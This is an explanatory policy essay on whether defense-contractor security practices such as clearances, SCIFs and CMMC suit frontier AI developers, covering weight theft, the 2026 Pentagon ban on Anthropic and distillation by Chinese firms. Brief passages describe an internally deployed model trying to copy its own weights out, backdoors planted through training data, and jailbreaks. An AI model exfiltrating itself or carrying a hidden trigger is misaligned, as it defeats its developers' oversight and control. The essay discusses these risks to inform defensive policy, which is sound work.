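# How frontier AI companies differ from defense contractors, and which defense security practices still fit

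## How defense contractors are secured, and what AI developers have to protect

AI developers are companies that train and sell the most capable general-purpose AI models, the best known being OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A defense prime is a company, such as Lockheed Martin, that contracts directly with a government to build major weapons or other military systems. Foreign intelligence services have good reason to want what both kinds of company hold. Over decades, the United States has built up detailed rules for defense contractors about who may see protected information, where, and on which machines. It has no comparable rules for AI developers, which largely decide for themselves how much to spend on security.

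Some people want the government to secure AI developers much as it secures defense contractors. Others often object that the industries differ too much, but each difference may rule out some defense security practices and not others. AI developers own their secrets, sell access to the public around the world, run their models in many data centers, release new models often and publish some of their research, while a maker of bombers does little of this. Judging which practices still fit requires knowing what they are and how they work.

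### Classified contracts

Companies that handle classified US government information must follow the rules of the National Industrial Security Program (NISP), which President George H. W. Bush created by executive order in January 1993. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Defense Department, supervises most of these companies.

A company enters the program through a contract and can't apply for a clearance on its own. A government agency, or a contractor that already has a clearance, must sponsor it and show that the work requires access to classified information. DCSA then examines the company. If the company passes, it receives a facility clearance, which is the government's finding that it may have access to classified information up to a certain level. Despite the name, the finding concerns the legal entity and the people who run it as much as any building.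 The senior manager, the security officer and the official in charge of insider threats all need personal clearances.

Part of that examination concerns who could give the company orders. The company must declare foreign shareholders, foreign directors, foreign debts and income from abroad. If DCSA finds foreign ownership, control or influence, it can often accept a remedy instead of refusing the clearance. For a small foreign shareholder, a board resolution that excludes the shareholder from classified matters may be enough. For a company with a foreign parent, the remedy can go as far as a proxy agreement, under which cleared US citizens vote the parent's shares.

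Employees need clearances too. The company nominates the people whose work requires access, and the government looks into their finances, foreign contacts, criminal records and past conduct. It keeps checking their records for as long as they hold the clearance. Only US citizens can get a full clearance, though a narrow exception gives limited access to foreigners with rare skills. Even cleared employees may see only the information their job requires, a principle known as need to know.

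Contractors do classified work in rooms that the government has approved. The most sensitive intelligence material requires a Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility, or SCIF, which must follow rules for its walls, doors, alarms and soundproofing, and does not allow personal phones inside. Computers that process classified data need a separate authorization, in which an official decides that the system is safe enough to operate. The authorization usually covers only the configuration that the official examined. Many of these systems also have an air gap, meaning no network connection to the outside world.

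After that, DCSA reviews cleared companies periodically. Between visits, the companies inspect themselves and report suspicious contacts, security incidents and changes of ownership. A company that fails badly can lose its clearance and the business that depends on it. Individuals who intentionally mishandle classified information can also go to prison, according to *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organization RAND.

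There is little public data on how well the NISP works. For that reason, Mitch and colleagues could not determine which approach produces the best security when they compared it with rules for nuclear plants, chemical facilities, hospitals, payment cards and other sectors. Their interviewees disagreed about the NISP's detailed instructions. One security manager liked them because they left little doubt about what to do. Others found prescriptive rules too rigid for the variety of real workplaces, and one expert warned that companies may meet the listed requirements and assume they are secure.

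### Unclassified defense information

Defense suppliers also handle a lot of sensitive but unclassified information, such as technical drawings and test data. The government calls much of this controlled unclassified information and protects it under separate rules. A standard contract clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, requires contractors to protect this information on their own computers and to report cyber incidents within 72 hours. NIST SP 800-171, a publication of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists the required protections. The version now in force has 110 requirements, including ones on access control, logging and encryption. These rules can apply even to a supplier with no facility clearance and no cleared employees.

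For years the Defense Department took contractors' word that they complied with security requirements. In 2019 its inspector general audited a sample and, as Mitch and colleagues recount, found contractors that lacked multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) and handled known software flaws poorly. Similarly, when the government began auditing hospitals proactively, it found that many lacked basic safeguards for patients' records. This is some of the better evidence in the area, and it bears directly on AI developers, whose security claims rest mostly on their own word.

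The department responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which adds verification to duties that mostly existed already. Level 1 covers basic contract information, Level 2 covers controlled unclassified information and follows the NIST list, and Level 3 adds protections against more capable attackers. The first phase has been in force since November 2025 and relies mainly on self-assessment. From November 10, 2026, a second phase would have required many contractors to pass an assessment by an accredited outside firm before they could win an award, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running* (2026).

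On July 13, 2026 the Department of War, as the Defense Department now also calls itself, suspended that phase before it began and set up a task force to reform the program. The main complaint was cost, especially for small and medium-sized companies. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that more than 1,100 responses came in and that more than half of the respondents supported the pause. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, also wanted the program to depend less on assessments at a single point in time. By late October the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). During the pause, contractors must still meet the NIST requirements, and the government checks compliance through contractors' self-assessments and its own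 evaluations.

"Defense contractor security" can mean cleared staff working in a windowless room or a supplier filling in a questionnaire about its office network. People who propose extending it to AI developers nearly always mean the first, which is much more expensive.

### What an AI developer has to protect

The most obvious asset is the model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) focuses on weights because training a model costs far more than running a stolen copy. Training requires data, know-how and a great deal of computing power. The report cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. A thief who has the weights avoids those costs, but still has to know the model's architecture (its basic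 structure, which the weights may reveal) and pay for inference, which means running the trained model to answer requests. RAND put the price of inference at under half a cent for roughly 750 words. A stolen copy also runs without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

Some features of model weights make them easier to protect. The files run to terabytes, so copying them takes time and creates conspicuous network traffic. Many people and programs use a model, but few need to read the weights themselves, so the developer can put them behind an interface that accepts requests and returns answers without releasing the files. But customers expect the model to be online at all hours, which limits how far the developer can isolate it.

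Algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper to train, have few of those advantages. RAND considered a model's architecture harder to protect than its weights because it is much smaller and many researchers and engineers need to know it. An employee could also memorize it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, was more hopeful in Situational Awareness, a 2024 essay series. Aschenbrenner thought that perhaps only dozens of people at a company truly need the key details of a given breakthrough, and pointed to trading firms that keep secrets an employee could give away in an hour's conversation. The comparison helps only up to a point, because trading firms mostly guard against competitors, which lack the capabilities of a foreign intelligence service.

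Unreleased models are a third concern. Some are next year's products, but *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay written after April 2026, describes several kinds that a developer may never sell: versions without safeguards, which staff use for testing; models that researchers have deliberately trained to deceive or cheat, to study that behavior; and models that do work inside the company, sometimes with access to the systems that train other models. A thief might well prefer one of these to the public product. The essay also raises the possibility that a model with access to internal systems could itself become an insider threat, for example by trying to copy its own weights out of the company. This risk has no real parallel at a defense prime, because a blueprint can't take actions.

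AI developers also need to protect the integrity of training. Someone who can alter the training data or code might make a model unreliable, or plant a behavior that appears only on a chosen signal. They wouldn't have to steal anything to do this, so alarms for large outgoing files don't help. RAND acknowledged that a model's integrity is important but left it outside the scope of its report. The Institute for Progress (IFP, 2025), a Washington think tank, warned of both sabotage of AI computing infrastructure and theft of models.

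The NISP is an incomplete guide on this last point, since its main purpose is to keep information secret. The Pentagon's supervision of production is a closer precedent. Its Defense Contract Management Agency stations staff inside contractors' plants to watch the work as it happens, while AI developers police their own safety, as *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) notes.

### Security levels, and where developers stand

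People who discuss AI security mostly use the five levels in RAND's 2024 report. The levels rate a company's defenses by the attackers they can probably stop, not by the rules the company follows, as a certification such as CMMC does. The budgets below are rough upper limits for a single operation.

| Level | Attackers the system should usually stop | Rough scale of the attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
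| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies and similar institutions | A hundred people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions | A thousand people, years, $1 billion |

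The top level, SL5, is defined more cautiously than the rest, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most such operations. Nobody can easily test a defense against a billion-dollar attack. A later project, the SL5 Standard, is an attempt to turn the SL5 goal into detailed requirements.

The most recent public estimate, in *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts developers at broadly SL3. If that is right, they can probably hold off criminals but not a serious effort by a state. However, the estimate is one writer's judgement and is not based on an audit. According to the essay, Anthropic has adopted one measure from the SL4 list, allowing only approved programs to run, and has made partial progress on another, capping how fast data can leave its network.

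The same essay also describes incidents that seem inconsistent with SL3. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code. In April an unauthorized group got into Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model in limited release, through access the company had given a contractor. As far as has been reported, the group used the model but did not obtain a copy of it. Still, SL3 is supposed to cover insiders, and someone using a contractor's login is close to being one.

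In July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). A presidential memo the month before had directed national security agencies to help guard the most advanced AI models and their data centers from foreign adversaries (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*).

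### The case for the comparison, and the reply

Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness made the best-known early case for treating AI developers like defense contractors. It put the secrets of advanced AI on a par with the blueprints of the B-21 bomber and said that developers in 2024 were guarding them the way an ordinary software startup would. It called for protecting both training and inference with measures used for classified work: air-gapped data centers with the physical security of a military base, researchers working in SCIFs, security clearances, and constant test attacks by the National Security Agency.

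Two parts of the argument are still persuasive. First, a private company can't vet its staff as intrusively as the government can or threaten them with prison for leaks. Second, a developer that accepts a 10 percent slowdown for the sake of security falls behind its rivals, even if the country would be better off if every developer accepted it. But government methods don't guarantee security. Aschenbrenner's own list of foreign spies' successes includes the theft of 22 million security clearance files from the US government. The description of the developers is also more than two years old, and they have improved since then if the SL3 estimate is even roughly right.

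People still make this argument. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, November 30, 2026) says that Washington must treat the security of these companies as a national security responsibility, not a private business decision.

Advocates of a light touch argue that developers already have strong reasons of their own to prevent theft and disaster. *When the world's at stake* (War on the Rocks, 2025) summarizes this argument and then disputes it. The argument holds for theft by a competitor, but it is less convincing where most of the harm from a stolen model would fall on other people, because a company has little commercial reason to pay to prevent that harm.

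A more practical reply is that the danger is real but the method may be wrong. Mitch and colleagues found no single best model among the systems they compared and concluded that security rules have to suit an industry's structure and existing incentives. They also point out that the NISP is meant to protect government information handled by contractors, whereas the rules for nuclear plants are meant to protect the public from accidents. AI developers are arguably more like nuclear plants than defense contractors in this respect.

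AI developers might adapt staff vetting by keeping the purpose of a clearance but changing the rule about who can pass. A clearance system that in practice admits only citizens would shut out many of the researchers they employ. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Khawam and Schnabel, 2026) proposes vetting people according to the risk they pose, so that developers can keep hiring from abroad.

### When a difference matters

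Whether a defense security practice suits AI developers depends partly on how that practice works, which both sides of the debate tend to overlook. Some argue that AI developers need the same security as bomber makers because AI models are as important as bombers. Others argue that defense security can't work for AI developers because they are nothing like bomber makers.

A better test is to ask how a security practice stops an attacker, and whether it could still do so without the feature that differs between the industries. If the practice depends on that feature, it fails unless there is a substitute, such as risk-based vetting in place of a citizenship rule. A practice that never relied on the feature carries over unchanged, however striking the difference is.

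A locked server room works equally well however many customers a company has. A classified aircraft program may have one customer, while a popular AI model may have hundreds of millions. The lock keeps people from touching the server, so nobody can pull out a drive or plug in a device. An AI model's customers never come near the room, because they send their requests over a network. The lock does nothing to stop an attacker who comes in over that same network. The test shows only whether a practice still does its job, not whether that job is enough.

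An air-gapped machine has no connection to the outside, so it cannot serve even one remote customer, and the total number of customers makes no difference. A developer could in principle still air-gap some of its machines and sell remote access only on others.

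## Who owns the secret and who pays to protect it

The government owns most of the classified secrets that a prime defense contractor guards, and it pays most of the cost of guarding them. An AI developer owns its model weights and uses money from investors and customers to protect them. These differences affect what the law can require of each company and what each could lose by refusing.

Mitch and colleagues compared US security regimes and asked why each one exists. Electric utilities depend on each other, so they need common rules to stop one careless company from bringing down the grid. A nuclear plant or a chemical site could harm many people outside its fence, and its owner would bear only part of the loss. An owner who counts only its own losses will spend too little on prevention, which economists call a market failure.

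The NISP and the rules for unclassified defense information extend the government's own protections to information that it shares with companies. Neither is designed to correct a market failure, as Mitch and colleagues point out, so they offer little help in making an AI developer pay to prevent harm to other people.

### What the government may classify

Most classification follows Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in December 2009. Under the order, an authorized official may classify information only if the government owns it, controls it, produced it or had someone else produce it. The information must also concern a listed subject, such as weapons systems, intelligence activities, or scientific and technological matters relating to national security. The official must reasonably expect disclosure to damage national security and be able to describe the damage.

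An official could make a good case that the weights of a leading model fit a listed subject and that their theft would do damage. The obstacle is ownership, because a company that trains a model with investors' money has produced it for itself. The word "control" doesn't obviously help. The order defines it as the power of the agency that originated the information to regulate access to it, and no agency originated the weights. Counting export controls or a future licensing rule as control would stretch that definition, though a government lawyer might argue for it.

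Defense contractors' own inventions face the same test. Under the NISP's longstanding rules, an agency can classify something a contractor developed independently only if the work draws on classified information the contractor already had, or if the government first acquires an interest in it. Prime contractors do develop some products on their own initiative. Lockheed Martin's *2025 Annual Report* names several autonomous systems, including Vectis, that the company developed with its own money before the military had set formal requirements. But a company that has worked on classified aircraft for decades will often use some of that knowledge in a new one, whereas a general-purpose model trained mostly on public text has no such link to classified information.

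The government could bring a model into the classification system by paying a developer to train it, training it on classified documents, or buying the rights to an existing one. The first two would leave the developer's commercial models outside the system, and the third would be very expensive for a model that earns billions of dollars.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), DCSA vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance. The Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of Anthropic models for national security customers, since March 2025. The clearance allowed Anthropic to support classified projects, but it did not make the weights of the company's commercial models classified. The NISP therefore gives the government no general power to dictate how Anthropic guards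 those weights.

### Laws that reach private knowledge

Congress has sometimes restricted knowledge that the government never owned. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called restricted data, which the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 kept. The category covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of plutonium and enriched uranium, and on the use of those materials to produce energy. Data in these areas is restricted regardless of who owns it, unless the government has removed it from the category. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because the restriction applies from the moment someone works it out.

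The government has rarely used this power against private work. In 2001 the Department of Energy classified parts of SILEX, a laser process for enriching uranium, as privately generated restricted data. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. A district judge temporarily blocked publication, but the government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere. No higher court decided whether the First Amendment allows such a restriction.

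A model that could reproduce a nuclear bomb design might contain restricted data. The Atomic Energy Act would then apply because of the design, not because of how powerful the model is. The act wouldn't cover a model without such a design, even if it were just as valuable to a foreign state for writing software or breaking into networks.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers many more technologies. If a defense agency believes that publishing a patent application would harm national security, the patent office can order the inventor to keep the invention secret, even if the government has no stake in the invention. The office can renew the order each year. Inventors who comply can seek compensation. Knowingly disobeying the order is punishable by up to two years in prison.

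Secrecy orders start with a patent application, however, so an AI developer can easily avoid them by keeping its weights and best training methods as trade secrets. The developer would give up the patent, but a patent would have required it to publish the method anyway.

These laws show that Congress could protect privately owned AI secrets. But each has a fairly clear trigger, either a nuclear subject or a patent application. A law on AI would need its own trigger, perhaps the computing power used in training or the results of capability tests. It would also face the constitutional question that the *Progressive* case left open, especially if it required review before publication.

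Private ownership matters less once a theft has happened. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 makes it a crime to steal a trade secret for the benefit of a foreign government, with a maximum sentence of 15 years. Employees of AI developers can therefore go to prison for passing secrets to a foreign state, which weakens Aschenbrenner's point that only the government can make that threat. The law applies only if the owner took reasonable measures to keep the secret, but these may fall far short of what would stop a foreign intelligence service. Before a theft, an AI developer has no equivalent of the duties that a classified contract imposes, such as clearances, approved rooms and inspections.

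### How each company pays for security

A prime defense contractor can count guards, alarms, secure rooms and security officers as a cost of its government work. Federal contracting rules have long let contractors charge for plant protection, including the cost of meeting military requirements. Companies usually treat these costs as overhead and spread them across their contracts.

Suppose a company spends $100 million a year on security and spreads that overhead across its work. If government contracts make up 80 percent of that work, the company would assign $80 million to them. Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the government repays the contract's share of the allowable costs and usually adds a fee. Under a fixed-price contract, the company has to estimate the expense in advance, include it in the price and absorb any overrun. The government also pays for contractors' background investigations.

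Contractors don't recover all their security costs. A small supplier may have to improve its network before it wins any contract that would pay for the work, which helps explain the complaints about the cost of CMMC. But a large prime contractor with steady government business can expect its main customer to cover most of its security spending. That customer also owns the secrets and would suffer from their loss.

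An AI developer can also try to pass the cost of security on through its prices, but its customers can switch to a rival that spends less on security, and few would notice any difference in the product. For example, a law firm that uses a model to review contracts wants its own documents kept private, but it has little reason to pay more to stop a foreign government from copying the model's weights.

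The leading developers could afford much more security than they had a few years ago. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz reads the company's filing for its stock market listing as showing about $131 billion on hand and a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. Anthropic's run-rate revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was about $81 billion by October 31, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). One percent of that would be about $810 million a year for security.

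Most of the money goes to computing, though. EconoTimes also reports that Anthropic had $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing capacity and related infrastructure, and expected to incur about half of that by the end of 2030. Extra spending on security would compete with spending on the computing power a developer needs to keep up with its rivals.

### What losing government business would cost

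How much the loss of its clearance would hurt a company depends on who else buys from it.

In 2024 the US government accounted for about 73 percent of Lockheed Martin's sales, international customers for 26 percent, and US commercial and other customers for 1 percent. The company's sales were $75.0 billion in 2025, so if those shares stayed about the same, roughly $55 billion came from the US government that year. Many of the foreign sales also depend on the US government, which either arranges them or must approve the export, so the company could not survive a complete break with the government in anything like its present form.

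Anthropic is now about the same size but has very different customers. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, 45 percent more than in the quarter before (Wheatley, 2026, *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B*). About 11,900 customers pay it more than $100,000 a year, according to the Chinese technology news site 钛媒体 (2026, *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元*). Anthropic's largest known agreement with the Pentagon, from July 2025, was worth up to $200 million over two years.

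| | Lockheed Martin | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Annual sales | $75.0 billion (2025) | About $81 billion (October 2026 run rate) |
| US government business | About $55 billion a year, if the 2024 share held | Up to $100 million a year from the Pentagon agreement |
| Share of sales | About 73% | About 0.1% |

The figure for Anthropic understates its total government business because it leaves out sales to other agencies and to contractors that build Claude into products for the government. Even if the true figure were 20 times higher, it would still be only about 2.5 percent of revenue. The larger risk for an AI developer is that the government might scare away its private customers, and the Trump administration tried something close to that in February 2026.

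### The 2026 ban on Anthropic

The dispute concerned how the military could use Claude. In fall 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept a contract term allowing "all lawful uses" of its models. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to drop them. He threatened either to label it a supply-chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions. Anthropic refused.

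On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The formal designation, dated March 3, was narrower and excluded Anthropic from procurements for national security systems.

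The announcement about contractors threatened Anthropic with much more than the loss of a contract. If it had stood, a cloud company or a bank with a small military contract might have had to choose between the Pentagon and Claude. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. One partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". A loss of $5 billion, for example, would be about 6 percent of the October run rate and a larger share of what the company was earning in the spring.

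Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. The California court suspended the measures on March 26. The other case went directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., which refused on April 8 to suspend the separate designation. The government technology news site MeriTalk reported that, after these rulings, Anthropic could work with other agencies but not on Pentagon contracts, and defense contractors could use Claude outside their Pentagon work.

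On August 27 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. It also found that the law behind the March designation, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, was meant for risks of sabotage by an adversary and did not let Hegseth order every defense contractor to avoid Anthropic. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than comparable AI models, and it did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it.

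The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank, sided with the Pentagon. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued on its behalf that the court gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a vendor of critical AI keeps control over lawful uses. The court accepted that the Pentagon may choose another vendor, and this uncertainty is a reasonable ground for doing so, but it is a weaker ground for telling unrelated companies to stop buying Claude.

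The appeals court reached a different result on September 25, under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. The judges voted two to one to let the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from defense work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, Associated Press, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had reasonably feared that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the contract allowed. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, which had backed Anthropic in court, complained that the ruling left contractors less sure of what counts as a supply-chain risk (CCIA, *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026).

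On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, an entry in Clearinghouse's public database of lawsuits. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed similar rulings in favor of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

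So far the ban has not visibly hurt Anthropic's overall growth. The 45 percent rise in revenue came while the Pentagon's exclusion was in force, though revenue might have grown faster without it. The March injunction stopped the broadest measures after a month, so nobody knows what a lasting ban on dealings with contractors would have done. Anthropic still warns in its prospectus that the government's attitude could hurt its relations with customers, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026).

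The episode suggests that exclusion from contracts is a weak sanction against a large AI developer. Anthropic knew the sanction was coming and refused anyway, which a defense prime could hardly have done. The government also found it hard to do without the product. The day after the formal designation, a senior Pentagon official wrote to Anthropic that a contract was "very close". In April, according to news reports that the court cited, the National Security Agency and NASA began deploying Mythos, one of Anthropic's newest models.

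This is only one case, and the demand Anthropic refused was to give up restrictions it considered part of its reason for existing, not to improve security. It might well have agreed to stronger locks or stricter vetting, since it had already accepted 18 months of scrutiny to get its clearance. Government business can evidently lead a developer to meet defense standards for the systems that serve the government. It is much less likely to lead one to rebuild the security of the whole company, which would cost more and slow the commercial work that brings in nearly all the revenue.

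### Legislation instead of a contract

Congress could impose the duty directly. The government already licenses and inspects nuclear power plants, which it doesn't own either. Mitch and colleagues sketch a similar law for AI. Developers of high-risk models would register them and submit security plans to a new institute in the Commerce Department. The institute would inspect the companies, carry out test attacks and impose penalties up to suspending operations.

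They compare this with a program that would authorize developers to sell to federal agencies if they met security standards. The program would cover only companies that want federal business, and strict requirements might drive some of them away. Anthropic's revenue figures make that a serious problem. A law would apply to every developer above the threshold, whoever its customers were.

Legislation would also hold all domestic developers to the same standard, so a developer would not fall behind the others because it spent more on security. Foreign rivals could still spend less, and smaller companies might struggle with the cost. The government could cover part of that cost by giving developers access to its personnel vetting and its teams that simulate attacks, as Mitch and colleagues suggest.

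The government already has some legal power over AI developers apart from contracts. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. But controlling who may receive a model is different from requiring a company to protect its weights, and a general security duty would probably need a new law.

The electricity industry offers some support for this approach. Its security and reliability standards were voluntary for years, and some companies did not fully follow them. After the 2003 blackout, the largest in the grid's history, Congress gave the industry's standards body the power to penalize companies that broke the rules.

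Other cases show how a law can fall short. The government office that enforces the privacy of health records lost 30 percent of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, while complaints and breaches rose. Congress required security plans and government review for high-risk chemical plants, much as an AI law might. It let the legal authority for those rules expire in 2023, and the responsible agency can no longer enforce them.

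## Selling access to consumers and businesses everywhere

An air force that buys a fighter jet takes delivery of it, and can then take it apart or pass it to a country that the seller distrusts. A customer of an AI developer sends requests over the internet and receives only the model's answers. The developer runs the model on machines that it owns or rents, and the weights stay there.

A developer can sell this kind of access to far more people than any arms maker deals with. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (June 2026) said that hundreds of millions of people had access to its newest public model. OpenAI reported about 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in October 2025. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that nearly 80 percent of Claude's consumer use was outside the United States. Foreign customers account for only about a quarter of Lockheed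 Martin's sales, though the two shares aren't strictly comparable, since one measures use and the other revenue. Better figures are scarce because, as *Gatekeeping the Frontier* from the British defense think tank RUSI points out, developers don't disclose their customers worldwide.

### How sellers check their customers

A legal US arms export has a named recipient. The State Department licenses sales by companies, and the Pentagon manages sales between governments. A buyer of major equipment promises in writing not to pass it on without US permission, and US officials can check whether it keeps that promise. The State Department's program, Blue Lantern, investigates buyers before and after a sale. The Pentagon's program, Golden Sentry, goes as far as counting Stinger missiles and night-vision devices by serial number and inspecting where the buyer stores them.

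Even these checks can fall behind. In January 2024 the Pentagon's inspector general reported that counts were overdue for about $1.0 billion of the $1.7 billion in closely monitored equipment sent to Ukraine. Counting equipment is especially hard during a war, and an overdue count doesn't mean that anyone diverted it. But the closely monitored equipment came to roughly 40,000 items, and a popular AI model has thousands of times as many users.

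AI developers have a looser version of each step. They usually know a customer's email address and payment card, and OpenAI has asked some businesses for government identification before giving them access to its more advanced models. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, told a congressional commission that the big US developers block their services in China, and that China's own firewall blocks them too. Since September 2025, Anthropic has also refused to serve majority Chinese-owned companies, wherever they operate.

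Developers monitor use after a sale. Automated filters called classifiers screen requests for signs of misuse, and the developer can close an account. For Fable 5, the model it released publicly in June 2026, Anthropic also keeps customers' data for 30 days so that staff can investigate jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's safeguards.

A developer sees more of how its product is used than an arms inspector does, because every request passes through its systems, while an inspector might see a missile once a year. But the inspector knows who holds the missile, whereas the developer may know only that a customer has a working payment card. That customer can hide their location or use someone else's identity. Harmful requests can also look like ordinary work. A programmer who wants to fix a security flaw and a hacker who wants to exploit it both start by asking where it is.

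In late 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to automate most of a hacking operation against about 30 targets. Anthropic detected the group through its monitoring and closed the accounts, but the hackers had already broken into a few targets. Lohn notes that the hackers' tools and techniques were unremarkable, and that their advantage came from how many approaches the AI could try.

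### Use without possession

Cases like this one support an objection to securing AI developers in the way that the government secures defense contractors:

1. Defense security works mainly by denying an adversary possession of a weapon and its design.
2. A developer that sells to the public lets an adversary use the model without possessing it.
3. The adversary can also collect the model's answers and train a copy on them.
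4. Guarding the weights therefore protects less than guarding a weapon does.

It is broadly true that frontier AI companies sell access to consumers and businesses everywhere and defense contractors don't. A foreign air force that can't acquire a B-21 bomber also can't pay for temporary use of one.

The second is true only of models that are on sale, and only of the versions on sale. When Lohn testified in April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model was available only to selected organizations, so China would have had to steal it to learn what it could do. A customer also gets the model with its safeguards on, while a thief can remove them by training the model further. An intelligence service that asks an American company's model for help shows the company what it is working on, which it could avoid by using a stolen copy.

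That leaves the third premise, which depends on how good a copy someone can make from answers alone.

### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another to copy some of its abilities. The copier writes many questions on a subject such as programming, collects the stronger model's answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The copier never sees the original's weights, and picks up only the abilities that the questions draw out. Developers also routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

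In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this to Claude without permission. Anthropic said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges, over 13 million of them by MiniMax. The companies focused their questions on Claude's strongest abilities, such as reasoning, coding and using software tools. To get around the ban on Chinese customers, they used resellers that spread the traffic over many accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within a day.

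This account comes from Anthropic, which made the accusation and has a commercial interest in the matter. But Lohn notes that OpenAI and Google's parent company have also accused Chinese developers of training on their models' outputs.

The campaigns were hard to stop partly because they averaged fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily exceed. No single account needs to look suspicious, so the developer has to notice that thousands of accounts are behaving alike.

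The campaigns were probably cheap, too. RAND's 2024 figure was about half a cent for 750 words, so 16 million answers of that length would cost about $80,000. Long programming sessions cost far more, but even at 50 times that price the total would be about $4 million, compared with the $78 million RAND cited for training GPT-4.

The copier still needs a capable model of its own to start from. Sixteen million answers of 750 words come to about 16 billion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion tokens, roughly 900 times as many, in the first stage of training its V3 model. Stolen answers can't replace that stage, but they are more useful in later ones, where developers use much less data to teach particular skills.

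Lohn puts Chinese models about half a year behind the leading American ones. Outsiders can't easily tell how much wider the gap would be without distillation, because the Chinese companies also have skilled researchers and a lot of computing power.

Hardly any defense security practices help against distillation, because guards, clearances and air gaps protect the model's weights, which a distiller doesn't need. The useful defenses are more like a bank's fraud detection. Anthropic's launch post for Fable 5, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, describes a classifier that looks for distillation. When it flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. According to Lohn, the Claude Code source that Anthropic accidentally leaked in spring 2026 also contained a routine meant to poison models trained to copy the product.

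The law on distillation is also less clear than the law on stolen files. Lohn could not say with confidence that distillation violates the main US law against hacking, the copyright rules for digital works or the Economic Espionage Act. A Senate bill from April 2026, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, might settle part of this, though Lohn doubts it is strong enough.

### When the answer itself is controlled

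An adversary may not need a copy of the model if a single answer contains what it wants. The United States restricts exports of technical information as well as goods. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover information needed to design, make or operate weapons, and the Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover technology with both civilian and military uses.

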